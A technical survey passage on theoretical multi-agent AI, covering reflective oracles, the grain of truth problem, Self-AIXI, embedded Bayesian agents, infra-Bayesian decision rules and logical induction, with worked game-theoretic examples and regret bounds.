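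If $O$ is a limit-computable oracle, every environment in the class is also limit-computable, which puts an upper bound on the class. Other oracles can take the class beyond this bound. As Wyeth and colleagues explain, if a program never outputs anything, an oracle may complete its output in any way, so every environment is in the class of some reflective oracle. No single oracle covers them all, because there are only countably many programs. Wyeth and colleagues leave open whether anything beyond the computable measures is in the class of every reflective oracle.

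### Agents that know each other's policies

Suppose instead that each agent already knows the game and all the other policies, so it has nothing to learn. A's optimal policy then depends on its subjective environment, which depends on B's policy, which depends on A's. It is not obvious that there is a pair of policies in which each is optimal given the other.

The recursion theorem lets a program use its own source code, so the agents' policies can be defined in terms of one another. The construction starts with a procedure that takes programs for the game and for every agent's policy, constructs agent $i$'s subjective environment, and returns a program for an optimal policy in it. By the recursion theorem, there is a single program that receives the number $i$, writes out a version of itself for each agent, applies the procedure to these versions, and acts as the program that the procedure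 returns. This single program never gets stuck, because constructing a program does not require running it, and the constructed program only queries the oracle about the other agents. Each agent's policy is therefore a best response to the others' actual policies.

The policies also remain best responses after histories that never occur, which makes them a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Suppose agent 1 can either divide four coins equally or keep three and give agent 2 one, and agent 2 then accepts the division or destroys all the coins. If agent 2's policy is to destroy the coins unless the division is equal, agent 1's best response is to divide them equally. This is a Nash equilibrium, and agent 2 never has to carry out its threat. But it is not subgame-perfect, because after an unequal division agent 2 would get one coin by accepting and none by destroying them. An informed reflective agent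 in agent 2's position would therefore accept, and agent 1, knowing this, keeps three coins.

Leike and colleagues conclude that every computable game has a subgame-perfect equilibrium in limit-computable policies. This result extends the equilibrium theorem for one-round games to games of any length, but it still assumes that the agents know each other's policies.

### From the 2015 construction to the current proofs

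The construction took shape over three papers.

| | Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015 | Leike and colleagues, 2016 | Wyeth and colleagues, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior weights | a program can approximate them to any precision | lower semicomputable | lower semicomputable |
| Mixture | rejection sampling | division by its own completion | the same idea, as an explicit program $Q$ |
| Optimal policy | stated without proof | proved for two actions | proved for any finite number of actions |
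| Class of policies | not constructed | not constructed | constructed |

In their 2016 paper, Leike and colleagues said that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem immediately implied convergence for Bayesian agents in a known repeated game. Wyeth and colleagues object that the paper did not construct the class of policies the theorem needs or prove that the theorem's conditions hold. Leike and colleagues also claimed that each agent must know the others are Bayesian, but this is unnecessary because a belief that covers all reflective policies already covers the Bayesian ones.

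Wyeth and colleagues also correct the 2016 paper's description of the mixture as lower semicomputable on a machine with the oracle. Without an oracle, a program can approximate another program's output probabilities from below by trying out all possible coin flips. A program can't list the oracle's random replies in this way, so the approximation may not be possible. Wyeth and colleagues therefore require only that some program with the oracle outputs each symbol with the right probability.

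The newest paper is dated September 2024, but Wyeth announced it only in August 2025, when no journal had yet published it. In the announcement, Wyeth corrected a small error, a mention of oracle access in a proof that does not use it. Wyeth was still presenting the work in May 2026, according to a University of Waterloo seminar notice, *The Grain of Truth Problem for (Bayesian) Game Theory and Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

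## Agents that predict their own actions as part of the world

Reflective AIXI has hypotheses about agents that predict it, but none about itself. Its model of the world takes its own actions as inputs, which it chooses by planning. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by Alexander Meulemans, Rajai Nasser and colleagues, argues that this leaves out part of the world. Other agents act on their beliefs about the agent, so to predict them, it should also predict itself.

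Reflective AIXI doesn't need a self-model to predict an opponent that models it, because the opponent's policy is already part of the agent's subjective environment. A self-model can, however, replace planning, as in Self-AIXI, and it can let the agent treat its own actions as evidence about similar agents.

### Prediction in place of planning

AIXI learns about its environment but not about its own behaviour, and it works out its best plan from scratch in every round. In *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023), Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI, an agent that learns to predict its own later actions. It keeps the usual mixture $\xi$ over environments and adds a mixture $\zeta$ over policies. The mixture $\zeta$, which described an unknown opponent in the previous section, here describes the agent's uncertainty about which policy it is running. The agent updates $\zeta$ on its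 own past actions.

After a history $h$, Self-AIXI takes the action

$$\pi_S(h)=\arg\max_a\,Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a),$$

where $Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a)$ is the expected discounted reward if the agent takes $a$ now and $\zeta$ chooses every later action. AIXI maximises $Q^{*}_{\xi}(h,a)$ instead, which assumes that every later action is the best one available.

A two-round decision shows the difference. The agent, which knows the rewards, first chooses left or right. After left, "up" gives a reward of 1 and "down" gives 0. After right, either second action gives 0.6.

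| First action | AIXI | Self-AIXI, if it expects "up" half the time | Self-AIXI, if it expects "up" 90 per cent of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| right | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

AIXI goes left because it plans to choose "up" afterwards, whereas Self-AIXI goes left only if it assigns a probability above 60 per cent to choosing "up" then. Once it had gone left, it would always choose "up", because the choice would be between a reward of 1 and a reward of 0. An agent that underestimates how well it will act later can therefore give up reward it could have collected.

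Experience should correct that opinion. Self-AIXI always chooses an action that is, by its own estimate, at least as good as sampling one from $\zeta$. That action joins the history, so $\zeta$ comes to predict such improvements, and the next choice improves on a policy that already includes them. Catt and colleagues also tested a practical approximation of Self-AIXI against one of AIXI, using the same kind of tree mixture and tree search as Veness and colleagues. The Self-AIXI version did better in three environments and equally well in the other two.

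### Why a correct self-model is not enough

The main theorem of Catt and colleagues is that Self-AIXI comes to perform like AIXI. In every environment in the class, the expected difference between the best possible value under $\xi$ and the value of Self-AIXI's policy tends to zero on the histories that Self-AIXI produces. Another theorem extends this to values in the true environment, if $\xi$ also comes to predict correctly what would happen if AIXI's policy took over. The proofs assume that Self-AIXI's policy is in its own policy class, so that $\zeta$ learns to predict it, and they also need a condition on actions the agent does not take.

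To see why, suppose the agent faces the two-round decision again and again. Its self-model contains two policies:

- One has weight 0.9. It always goes right in the first round, and it always chooses "up" in the second, including after a left turn.
- The other has weight 0.1 and picks every action at random.

Only the random policy goes left, so if the agent considers going left, it must conclude that it is running the random policy and will choose "up" only half the time. Going left is then worth 0.5, while going right is worth 0.6. Looking further ahead makes left even less attractive, because a random policy also does worse later. The agent therefore goes right, as the first policy predicted, and the same reasoning applies in every repetition. The self-model contains the agent's actual policy and predicts its actions almost perfectly, yet the agent earns 0.6 each time while AIXI earns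 1.

Catt and colleagues' "sensible off-policy" condition excludes such cases. Let $\Delta$ be the gap between the best possible value and the value the agent expects under its self-model. The condition requires the expected gap after the worst action to be at most $1+\alpha$ times the expected gap after the action the agent takes. In the example, the gap is 0.5 after left and zero after right, so no finite $\alpha$ satisfies the condition.

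The rest of the proof is short. Let $\beta$ be the most that the agent expects to gain over its self-model by optimising a single action, and let each round count $\gamma$ times as much as the one before. Then

$$\Delta\le\beta+\gamma(1+\alpha)\,\Delta,\qquad\text{so}\qquad\Delta\le\frac{\beta}{1-\gamma(1+\alpha)} .$$

As $\zeta$ learns to predict the agent, $\beta$ falls to zero and $\Delta$ falls with it. This only works if $\gamma(1+\alpha)$ is below 1, so if $\gamma$ is 0.9, $\alpha$ must be below about 0.11. With $\gamma=0.9$, $\alpha=0.05$ and $\beta=0.001$, the bound on the gap is about 0.018.

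Wyeth and colleagues found a slip in the 2023 definition that affects cases like this one. One of its formulas for $Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}$ weights the policies by the agent's beliefs without updating them on the action it is considering. In the example, this formula gives left a value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, so the agent goes left. Wyeth and colleagues think this definition was probably unintended, because it conflicts with the rest of the paper. Their version treats an action as evidence about the policy that produced it.

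### Two repairs

Catt and colleagues left open which interesting policy classes contain Self-AIXI's own policy, $\pi_S$. If a class of environments lacks its mixture $\xi$, one can add $\xi$ as a further hypothesis with weight $w$, and the mixture stays the same because $(1-w)\xi+w\xi=\xi$. This doesn't work for policies because the missing member is $\pi_S$, not the policy mixture $\zeta$. Adding $\pi_S$ changes $\zeta$, which may in turn change $\pi_S$. This is the grain of truth problem again, but the policy the agent must predict is its own instead of an opponent's.

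Wyeth and colleagues solve this problem with the class of reflective policies and its mixture $\zeta$. The argument that reflective AIXI's policy belongs to this class also works for Self-AIXI's policy, so $\zeta$ dominates the latter. One version of the theorem uses a computable environment mixture, which cannot cover all computable environments. A second version removes this restriction by using one typed oracle for both policies and environments. Meulemans and colleagues obtained a similar result at about the same time.

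In this application, only one agent has to consult the oracle. Wyeth and colleagues expect convergence even if nothing in the real environment uses an oracle, provided the environment is in the class.

The oracle does not help with actions the agent avoids. Wyeth and colleagues call the condition "reasonable off-policy" and describe it as technical and slightly unnatural. They point out that nobody has shown it to hold for any pair of policy and environment classes. Catt and colleagues had conjectured that it holds for all but some exotic classes. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* reports that its own version of the condition fails for Solomonoff mixtures. A universal agent would use those mixtures, so the conjecture looks doubtful for the most important case.

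*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) introduces AIQI, an agent that, like Self-AIXI, acts on predictions of its own action values. The paper repeats the criticism that the original proof for Self-AIXI relies on unjustified assumptions. It adds ε-greedy exploration to Self-AIXI, so that the agent usually takes the action with the highest predicted value but takes a random one with a small probability ε. The paper then adapts its proof for AIQI to show that this version of Self-AIXI is asymptotically ε-optimal without those assumptions.

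The two-round decision shows how exploration helps. With ε at 0.1 and two actions, the agent chooses "up" after 95 per cent of its left turns. It now turns left sometimes even if it prefers right, so a self-model that has learned its behaviour must also accurately predict what follows a left turn. The agent then values left at about 0.95 and starts to prefer it. However, it never stops making random choices, even in worlds where a single wrong move does lasting damage.

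### One model for the agent and its surroundings

Self-AIXI predicts its own actions, but Meulemans and colleagues still class it as a decoupled agent because its beliefs about policies are separate from its beliefs about environments. Actions change only its beliefs about policies, and percepts change only its beliefs about environments, so it cannot use what it learns about itself to learn about the agents around it.

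Their embedded Bayesian agent has a single set of hypotheses, which they call universes. A universe $\lambda$ gives the probability of the agent's next action after each history as well as the probability of the next percept after that action. The agent's prediction is the mixture $\rho$ of all universes in its class, which splits into two parts:

$$\rho(a\mid h)\ \text{ (the self-model)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\rho(e\mid h,a)\ \text{ (the environment model)}.$$

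The agent applies Bayes' rule twice per round, once after its action and once after the percept. Either step may change its beliefs about everything in the universe.

Take two agents from the same developer that each either bid or pass in every round. The developer has a bold version, which bids 80 per cent of the time, and a cautious version, which bids 20 per cent of the time. It installed the same version in both agents, and each version is equally likely. Before acting, one of the agents gives the other a probability of 1/2 of bidding. If it bids, the probability that both are bold rises to 0.8, and the probability that the other bids in the same round becomes

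$$0.8\times0.8+0.2\times0.2=0.68 .$$

If it passes, that probability is 0.32. A decoupled agent would also become more confident that it was bold after bidding, but it would still give the other agent a probability of 1/2. Neither agent's action causes the other's, because the agents act independently within each universe. The link exists only in the agent's beliefs and comes from its uncertainty about a common cause.

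To choose an action, the agent must predict the result of each one. It could use the probabilities conditional on the action, here 0.68 and 0.32. Or it could treat the action as an intervention from outside and update only on percepts, in which case the other agent bids with probability 1/2 either way. Meulemans and colleagues choose the first option, partly because today's sequence models estimate conditional probabilities and do not easily support interventions. This choice also lets similar agents cooperate where classical game theory predicts defection, a conclusion that philosophers dispute.

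An embedded best response is a policy that maximises expected discounted reward when percepts are drawn from $\rho(e\mid h,a)$. This conditional probability is well defined only if $\rho$ gives every action a positive probability after every history, since one cannot condition on an impossible event. Meulemans and colleagues call this property a grain of uncertainty. An easy way to satisfy it is to include one universe in which everything happens at random.

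### What the agent gains from coupled beliefs

Meulemans and colleagues measure the connection between a policy $\pi$ and an environment $\nu$ by how much more probable the prior makes the pair than it would be if the two were independent:

$$S=\log_2\frac{w(\pi,\nu)}{w(\pi)\,w(\nu)} .$$

They call this the degree of functional similarity. In the bidding example, each matching pair has weight 1/2 and each version has weight 1/2 on its own, so $S$ is 1 bit. Solomonoff's bound limits an agent's total prediction loss to $-\log_2$ of the weight it gives to the true pair. The limit is 1 bit for the embedded agent and 2 bits for a decoupled agent that gives each of the four possible pairs a weight of 1/4.

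A prior that gives more weight to similar agents does worse when the agents differ. If it gives each matching pair a weight of 0.45 and each mixed pair 0.05, the bound is about 1.2 bits for a matching pair and 4.3 bits for a mixed pair.

These are only upper limits, and Meulemans and colleagues warn against reading too much into them. They describe strongly coupled priors that make the same predictions as their decoupled versions. They prove that coupling never makes predictions worse on average when universes are weighted by the coupled prior. In the example with only matching pairs, the average saving is about 0.1 bits after one round and approaches 1 bit over time. But this comparison holds the universe fixed, whereas changing an agent's design also changes its actions and therefore its universe.

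Whether agents should expect to meet agents like themselves depends on the prior. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a Solomonoff prior over universes always couples the agent's policy with its environment, because a universe with two identical agents is simpler when one description covers both. If a policy takes 100 bits to describe, two copies take little more than 100 bits, while two unrelated policies of that length take 200. A universe with a copy of the agent is then about $2^{100}$ times as probable as one with any particular unrelated agent.

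There are up to $2^{100}$ descriptions of 100 bits, so the unrelated partners can together have about as much weight as the single copy, and the agent need not be nearly certain of meeting a copy. The strength of the coupling then depends on how many bits the universal machine needs to express "the same policy again", and this number differs between machines.

Another objection to the whole construction is that a decoupled agent could behave in exactly the same way. An agent that computes an embedded best response uses only its environment model and ignores its self-model, so a decoupled agent whose only hypothesis was the environment $\rho(e\mid h,a)$ would choose the same actions. Meulemans and colleagues accept this, but reply that such a decoupled agent would be certain of its environment, whereas the embedded agent remains uncertain about which universe it is in. That difference affects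 behaviour once an agent uses its uncertainty to decide what to explore. They also prove that an embedded agent behaves exactly like a decoupled one if its prior treats policy and environment as independent. For an agent that plans fully, then, the new element is the prior. A decoupled agent could imitate the result but could not justify it in the same way.

Catt and colleagues see a safety advantage in keeping Self-AIXI's beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the environment, because people can then examine the agent's model of itself on its own. They expect such an agent to be easier to interpret and verify than one that combines the two in a single model.

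### Planning a few steps ahead

An embedded agent can use its self-model to plan less, as Self-AIXI does. In the version by Meulemans and colleagues, the agent plans $k$ steps ahead and uses $\rho$ to predict everything after that, including its own actions. If $\rho$ learns to predict an agent that plans $k$ steps ahead, planning another $k$ steps on top of that prediction amounts to planning about $2k$ steps. Repeating this process should extend the planning horizon without limit.

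The proof for a fixed $k$ needs the same kind of off-policy condition as Self-AIXI, and the negative result for Solomonoff mixtures applies here. Meulemans and colleagues therefore also consider agents that plan further ahead and estimate values more accurately as they get older. The convergence theorem for these agents does not need the condition. However, they do more of their own planning over time, which uses much of the computation that self-prediction was supposed to save.

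### A predictor that its own hypotheses can consult

If $\rho$ dominates the true universe, the agent's predictions of its own actions and percepts converge to the true probabilities with probability 1. The convergence is in total variation, meaning that the largest difference between the probabilities that the agent's beliefs and the true universe assign to any future event tends to zero. This holds even if the other agents keep learning, so the environment need not settle down.

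The requirement that the prior contain the true universe is harder to satisfy than its counterpart for AIXI. The true universe includes the agent's own policy, which depends on its prior and its method of planning. A designer can't fix the true universe first and then choose a prior that contains it, because changing the prior changes the agent, and therefore the universe.

Widening AIXI's hypotheses to cover actions does not enable it to model its own behaviour. In 2025 Wyeth and Hutter studied joint AIXI, which uses an ordinary Solomonoff mixture to predict actions and percepts jointly. Meulemans and colleagues explain that the agent is not lower semicomputable, so its own behaviour falls outside its hypothesis class. Joint AIXI fails to learn from certain adversarial sequences of actions and percepts.

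Meulemans and colleagues offer two ways to build a hypothesis class that does contain the agent. The first extends the reflective oracle to universes. The second uses a new universal predictor, which they call the reflective universal inductor, that programs in its own hypothesis class can query. Those programs can therefore include agents that use the inductor to make their own predictions. The inductor provides the predictions of the whole mixture directly, whereas an agent with a reflective oracle has to assemble its mixture from answers about single programs.

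The definition is circular, because the predictor averages over programs whose behaviour depends on the predictor. A toy version has one coin and two programs with equal weight. One program shows heads 90 per cent of the time. The other looks up the predictor's probability of heads, $p$, and shows heads with probability $1-p$. The predictor is consistent only if

$$p=\tfrac12\times0.9+\tfrac12\,(1-p),$$

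which gives $p=0.95/1.5$, or about 0.63.

Such a solution does not always exist. Suppose the second program shows heads if $p$ is below 1/2 and tails otherwise. If $p$ is below 1/2, the average is 0.95, and if it is 1/2 or more, the average is 0.45, so no value of $p$ is consistent. If the program could randomise when $p$ is exactly 1/2, that value would be consistent as long as the program showed heads a tenth of the time. An agent that always takes the better of two actions makes the same kind of abrupt switch. A universal inductor must handle infinitely many such dependencies at once, and Meulemans and colleagues prove that such an inductor exists. Its hypothesis class includes all computable universes, and embedded agents that use it satisfy the grain of truth condition. They point out that either the inductor or a reflective oracle can also repair Self-AIXI.

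### Equilibria for agents with coupled beliefs

A Nash equilibrium is defined on the assumption that the other agents' policies stay the same when one agent changes its action. Agents with coupled beliefs do not make this assumption, so Meulemans and colleagues propose new concepts for the behaviour such agents settle into. They build on Kalai and Lehrer's subjective equilibrium, in which each agent plays a best response to its own beliefs and nothing that actually happens contradicts them.

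| Concept | Each agent's policy is optimal given | What the agent expects if it deviates |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | the others' actual policies | the others' policies stay the same |
| Subjective Nash equilibrium | beliefs that match what actually happens | whatever its beliefs about the environment imply |
| Subjective embedded equilibrium | joint beliefs about itself and others that match what actually happens | whatever its beliefs imply once it updates them on its own action |
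| Embedded equilibrium | the actual universe, which everybody knows | whatever a shared distribution $q$ over universes implies |

The distribution $q$ in the last row describes how the agents' policies depend on one another, for example because they share genes or a designer. To predict what follows an action, the agents use the actual universe if the action has positive probability under the actual policies, and $q$ if it has probability zero.

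A coordination game shows what difference this makes. Two agents each choose "high" or "low". Each receives 1 if both choose high, 0.5 if both choose low, and nothing if their choices differ. Both choosing low is a Nash equilibrium, because neither agent can gain by switching alone. Now let $q$ give probability 0.49 to both choosing high, 0.49 to both choosing low and 0.01 to each mismatch. An agent that considers switching to high then expects the other to choose high with probability 0.49/0.50 = 0.98. Switching is worth 0.98 instead of 0.5, so both choosing low is not an embedded equilibrium for this $q$. Both choosing high is an embedded equilibrium, because switching to low would be worth only 0.49.

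If the others' policies never change under $q$, every Nash equilibrium is an embedded equilibrium. Every embedded equilibrium is also a subjective one, but some subjective embedded equilibria produce histories that no embedded equilibrium produces. In the decoupled theory, by contrast, Kalai and Lehrer showed that every subjective Nash equilibrium of a repeated game leads to the same histories as some ordinary Nash equilibrium.

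Meulemans and colleagues prove two convergence theorems for repeated games in which every agent sees all actions and knows its own rewards. If each agent's mixture has a grain of truth and a grain of uncertainty, the agents eventually play a subjective embedded equilibrium to within any ε, where ε measures the error in their beliefs. If they also all use the same mixture, and so start with identical beliefs, their play approaches that of an ε-embedded equilibrium. Identical starting beliefs are a strong assumption for agents that are supposed to be learning about one another.

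The results are weaker in games where agents see different things or do not know the rewards. Each agent's private history acts like a private signal that may be correlated with the others', and the agents converge only to a subjective equilibrium that allows for these signals.

In this wider setting, the distinction between the two subjective concepts also disappears. A decoupled agent can include in its prior the hypothesis that its environment copies its actions. It then makes the same choices as an embedded agent that believes it faces a twin, though it thinks its action causes the other agent's action. Meulemans and colleagues reply that simplicity supports the twin hypothesis, while a copying environment looks ad hoc. Their argument is about which prior is reasonable, since both kinds of agent have the same possible equilibria.

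The subjective equilibrium concepts rule out little when rewards are unknown. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, for any game and any deterministic policies, some beliefs make those policies a subjective embedded equilibrium. They prove the same for subjective Nash equilibria. For example, an agent that believes a single bid would end all its rewards will always pass and never discover its mistake. They conclude that agents need to explore actively, for instance by Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws one hypothesis from its current beliefs and acts on it for a while. They leave adapting this method to coupled beliefs for future research.

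## Agents whose hypotheses describe the world only in part

Reflective oracles and the reflective universal inductor both enlarge the hypothesis class to include agents as powerful as the agent itself. The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy instead proposed using hypotheses that describe the world only in part. For example, an agent that cannot compute another agent's next move may still notice that the other agent plays heads more often than tails.

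Kosoy accepted that reflective oracles show the grain of truth problem can be solved in principle, but she doubted that they lead to a final answer. All the agents must share the same oracle, out of many possible ones, and the oracle is uncomputable. Uncomputability worried her less, since a bounded version might exist. She thought the hardest objection to answer might be that few things in the physical world, apart from other agents, seem to require a reflective oracle. Agents meet many systems too complex to simulate, and she expected that an agent with a general ability to deal with such systems would also play well against its equals.

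### Hypotheses that are sets

Kosoy instead proposed incomplete hypotheses, which limit what may happen without assigning a probability to every outcome. For example, a hypothesis about two bits may be that they differ, with no claim about which is 1. Each incomplete hypothesis corresponds to a set of probability distributions, in this case all those that allow only 01 and 10. The agent doesn't assign probabilities to the distributions in the set. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty.

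Infra-Bayesianism grew out of these ideas, as Diffractor and Kosoy, in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, recount. (Diffractor is a pseudonym of Alexander Appel.) An infra-Bayesian agent judges a policy by its expected reward under the least favourable distribution in the set $\Psi$, and chooses

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{P\in\Psi}\,\mathbb{E}_P[\text{reward of }\pi].$$

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) illustrates the rule with an urn that holds red and black balls in unknown proportions. If the probability of red lies between 0.4 and 0.6, a bet that pays $100 on red is worth $40, and so is the same bet on black. A Bayesian's values for the two bets would have to add up to $100. No Bayesian prior can explain the usual result in experiments, where people value the two bets equally but less than the same bets on an urn they know to be half red.

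In matching pennies, suppose agent 1 wins if the coins match and knows only that agent 2 shows heads with probability between 0.6 and 1 in every round, whatever has happened before. Heads wins with probability at least 0.6, while tails might never win and choosing between them with equal probability wins half the time. The rule therefore selects heads, which guarantees an expected reward of at least 0.6 per round. This guarantee holds even if agent 2 is uncomputable or knows agent 1's policy in full, as long as agent 2's probabilities stay within the range.

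Kosoy's first version used a different rule. Her "Bayes-Savage" agents, named after the statistician Leonard Savage, minimise their largest possible regret. Regret is the gap between the best reward available under a distribution and the reward the agent gets. The two rules agree in the example above, but they differ if the range runs from 0.4 to 1. Let $x$ be the probability that agent 1 shows heads. Its regret is at most $0.2x$ when tails is the better choice and at most $1-x$ when heads is. The larger of these limits is smallest when they are equal, so the agent chooses $x=5/6$.

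| Rule | Agent 1 shows heads | Reward if agent 2's probability of heads is 0.4 | Reward if it is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best worst case | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Smallest maximum regret | 5/6 | 0.43 | 0.83 |

Kosoy originally rejected the worst-case rule because it seemed to prevent learning. If one set contains everything that might happen, good results in the past guarantee nothing about the future. Infra-Bayesianism avoids this by giving the agent many hypotheses, each of which is a set. The agent learns which hypotheses fit its experience and assumes the worst case only within a hypothesis.

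### Keeping to a plan after new evidence

Worst-case reasoning creates a difficulty that Bayesian agents do not have. For example, an agent may be in world A or world B, with no probabilities assigned to either. In both worlds, a light comes on half the time. If it stays off, the agent receives 0 in A and 1 in B. If it comes on, the agent can pass and receive 0.4, or bet and receive 1 in A and 0 in B.

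Before the light comes on, a plan to bet is worth 0.5 in both worlds. A plan to pass is worth 0.2 in A and 0.7 in B, so its worst case is 0.2 and the agent plans to bet. Once the light is on, however, the worst case seems to be 0 for betting and 0.4 for passing. An agent that considers only what can still happen therefore abandons its plan and passes.

Bayes-Savage agents avoid the problem by fixing their whole policy in advance. Infra-Bayesian agents use a modified form of updating, which *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) implements in a small program. When an observation rules out part of the future, the agent adds the value of that part to an offset attached to each distribution. In the example, B gets an offset of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and A gets none. Betting is still worth 0.5 in both worlds,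 so the agent bets. If every set has a single member, this update reduces to Bayes' rule.

### Regret bounds from 2024 to 2026

Kosoy's 2024 thesis studies a repeated choice whose actions have no lasting effects, known as a bandit problem. Each hypothesis $h$ assigns a set of distributions $h(x)$ to every action $x$. In each round the environment may use any distribution in the true hypothesis's set, and its choice may depend on the whole history. The benchmark is the reward that an agent could guarantee per round if it knew the true hypothesis $h^*$:

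$$V^*=\max_x\min_{P\in h^*(x)}\mathbb{E}_P[r],\qquad R_T=T\,V^*-\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t\Big].$$

If the true hypothesis gives agent 2 a probability of heads between 0.6 and 1, $V^*$ is 0.6. A regret $R_T$ of 100 after 10,000 rounds means the agent has averaged 0.59 per round.

Kosoy proved that when linear equations define the sets, regret grows at most like $\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors, so the average shortfall per round tends to zero. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, reduced the bound's dependence on the number of unknown parameters from quadratic to linear. They also studied small worlds that restart after each episode and in which actions have consequences within the episode, and improved the regret bound for these from order $T^{2/3}$ to order $\sqrt T$. Their method is not computationally efficient.

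Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, give the first learner of this kind that runs in polynomial time, for a special case in which the actions and the outcomes each fill a ball. The learner repeats one action in a block of rounds and tracks how far the average outcome strays from what it has seen before. If the average strays far enough, the learner updates its model and starts a new block. With a tuning parameter $\lambda$, each block costs about $\lambda$ and each round about $1/\lambda$. The learner needs only about $\log T$ blocks, so the total is roughly

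$$\lambda\log T+\frac{T}{\lambda},$$

and $\lambda=\sqrt T$ balances the two terms. Kosoy and Pathak had mostly proved a weaker bound of $T^{2/3}$ themselves, and they credit the AI model GPT-6 Astra with the improvement.

Small changes make the problem intractable. If the outcomes fill a simplex instead of a ball, the problem becomes NP-hard, so no polynomial-time method exists unless P = NP. This is a natural case, because a simplex is the set of all probability distributions over a finite list. The difficulty lies in planning the best action, so it remains even if the agent knows the true hypothesis.

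None of these bounds covers a setting close to AIXI's, where the hypothesis class includes all programs and the world never restarts. In early work, Kosoy defined a universal prior over incomplete hypotheses and hoped for game-theoretic guarantees, but the three later papers do not provide them. Kosoy and Pathak regard the grain of truth problem as still open, despite the progress with reflective oracles.

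### From betting markets to logical induction

To learn which sets are true, Appel and Kosoy's agent must estimate what each action will lead to. It does this with an imaginary betting market. Each hypothesis has a bettor who profits reliably if the hypothesis is true and the market's odds contradict it. The market sets odds that hold the bettors' total wealth constant, so no bettor can keep profiting. With 1,000 hypotheses, there is a 99 per cent probability that the total error, measured by a squared distance between distributions, stays below ln(200,000), or about 12.2, however many rounds there are.

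If a true hypothesis implies only that an action's reward is at least 0.7, a forecast of 0.9 is consistent with it even when the reward is always 0.8. An additional bettor profits from such overestimates and so forces the market to correct them.

Appel and Kosoy took the idea of a market partly from the work of Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, whose *Logical Induction* (2016) offers another way to reason about equals. It deals with statements whose truth is already settled but too hard to work out in time, such as "program B shows heads in round 1,000". A logical inductor is an algorithm that gives such statements probabilities and revises them every day. Each probability serves as the price of a share that pays 1 if the statement is true. The inductor must set these prices so that no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

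Suppose B shows heads in every even round and the inductor keeps its price at 0.5. A trader who buys heads in the even rounds pays 0.5 and receives 1 each time. The trader's profit is 250 after 1,000 rounds and grows without limit, so the inductor must learn the pattern. If no efficient test can distinguish B's coins from random ones that land heads 60 per cent of the time, the price converges to 0.6. The inductor doesn't need a hypothesis that describes B completely.

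Garrabrant and colleagues construct such an algorithm by listing the traders, limiting each one's losses and combining them into a single trader. They then search for prices at which this trader cannot gain more than a tiny amount, whichever statements turn out to be true. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a simpler relative of Kakutani's, guarantees that such prices exist, because the trades must vary continuously with the prices. The algorithm is computable, unlike a reflective oracle, but it takes far longer to run than the traders do.

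Two logical inductors can thus hold reasonable beliefs about each other, although each is too slow to be among the other's traders. But reasonable beliefs are not enough for good play. Suppose agent 2 can compute agent 1's price for "agent 2 shows heads", and shows heads exactly when the price is below 1/2. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of such a statement converges to 1/2, which prevents any efficient trader from exploiting it. But if agent 1 always shows the side that it thinks agent 2 is more likely to show, it loses every round. It can win half the rounds by tossing a fair coin, if agent 2 can't predict the toss.

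### Testing hypotheses by their promises

Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer apply a similar idea to decisions in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023). Each of their hypotheses consists of a recommended action and a predicted reward, rather than a description of the world. They call an agent rational if it tests every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follows those whose recommended actions bring the high rewards predicted.

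The theory also covers games. Roughly, such agents can settle into any pattern of play that gives each of them more than it could guarantee by itself. In the prisoner's dilemma with rewards of 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, an agent can guarantee 1. The agents can therefore settle into permanent cooperation or into patterns in which they nearly always defect.

Cooperation can last because the agent judges a hypothesis by the rounds in which it tests that hypothesis. The hypothesis "defect and receive 5" promises more than cooperation does, so the agent has to test it. If the other agent happens to defect in the same rounds, the agent receives only 1 and the hypothesis fails. The tests can become rare enough for both agents to average close to 3. But nothing in the definition makes the agents run their tests in the same rounds, so cooperation is consistent with the definition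 but can't be predicted from it.

### Games with opposed and common interests

The worst-case rule suits matching pennies, where the opponent gains when the agent loses. Kosoy points out that maximizing the worst case over a set has the same mathematical structure as a zero-sum game. Under this rule, an agent that knows nothing about its opponent chooses heads and tails with equal probability, so two such agents each get the equilibrium value of 1/2.

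Common interests are harder. Take the earlier coordination game, which pays both agents 1 if both choose high, 0.5 if both choose low and nothing otherwise. An agent that knows nothing about the other and chooses high with probability $x$ gets $x$ if the other chooses high and $(1-x)/2$ if it chooses low. The worst case is best when these are equal, at $x=1/3$. Two such agents expect

$$\tfrac19\times1+\tfrac49\times\tfrac12=\tfrac13 ,$$

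although both could have 1. Watching each other doesn't show them a way out. Once each has learned that the other chooses high a third of the time, high and low are both worth 1/3. They are in a Nash equilibrium, and it is the worst of the game's three.

A proponent can reply that infra-Bayesian learners are pessimistic only within a hypothesis. When choosing between hypotheses, algorithms such as Kosoy and Pathak's optimistically act on the most favourable one that the evidence still allows. If the class contains "when I choose high, so does the other", under which choosing high earns 1, both agents choose high in the first round and succeed.

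Optimism works less well when the agents prefer different outcomes, as in the battle of the sexes, because their most optimistic hypotheses can't both be true. *Infra-Bayesian haggling* argues that in repeated games between two such agents the result is typically, though not always, Pareto-efficient, meaning that neither agent could do better without the other doing worse. That would be a stronger result than convergence to an equilibrium, since mutual defection is an equilibrium but isn't Pareto-efficient. But the argument is an informal sketch, so the case for infra-Bayesian agents is much weaker in games with common interests than in zero-sum games.

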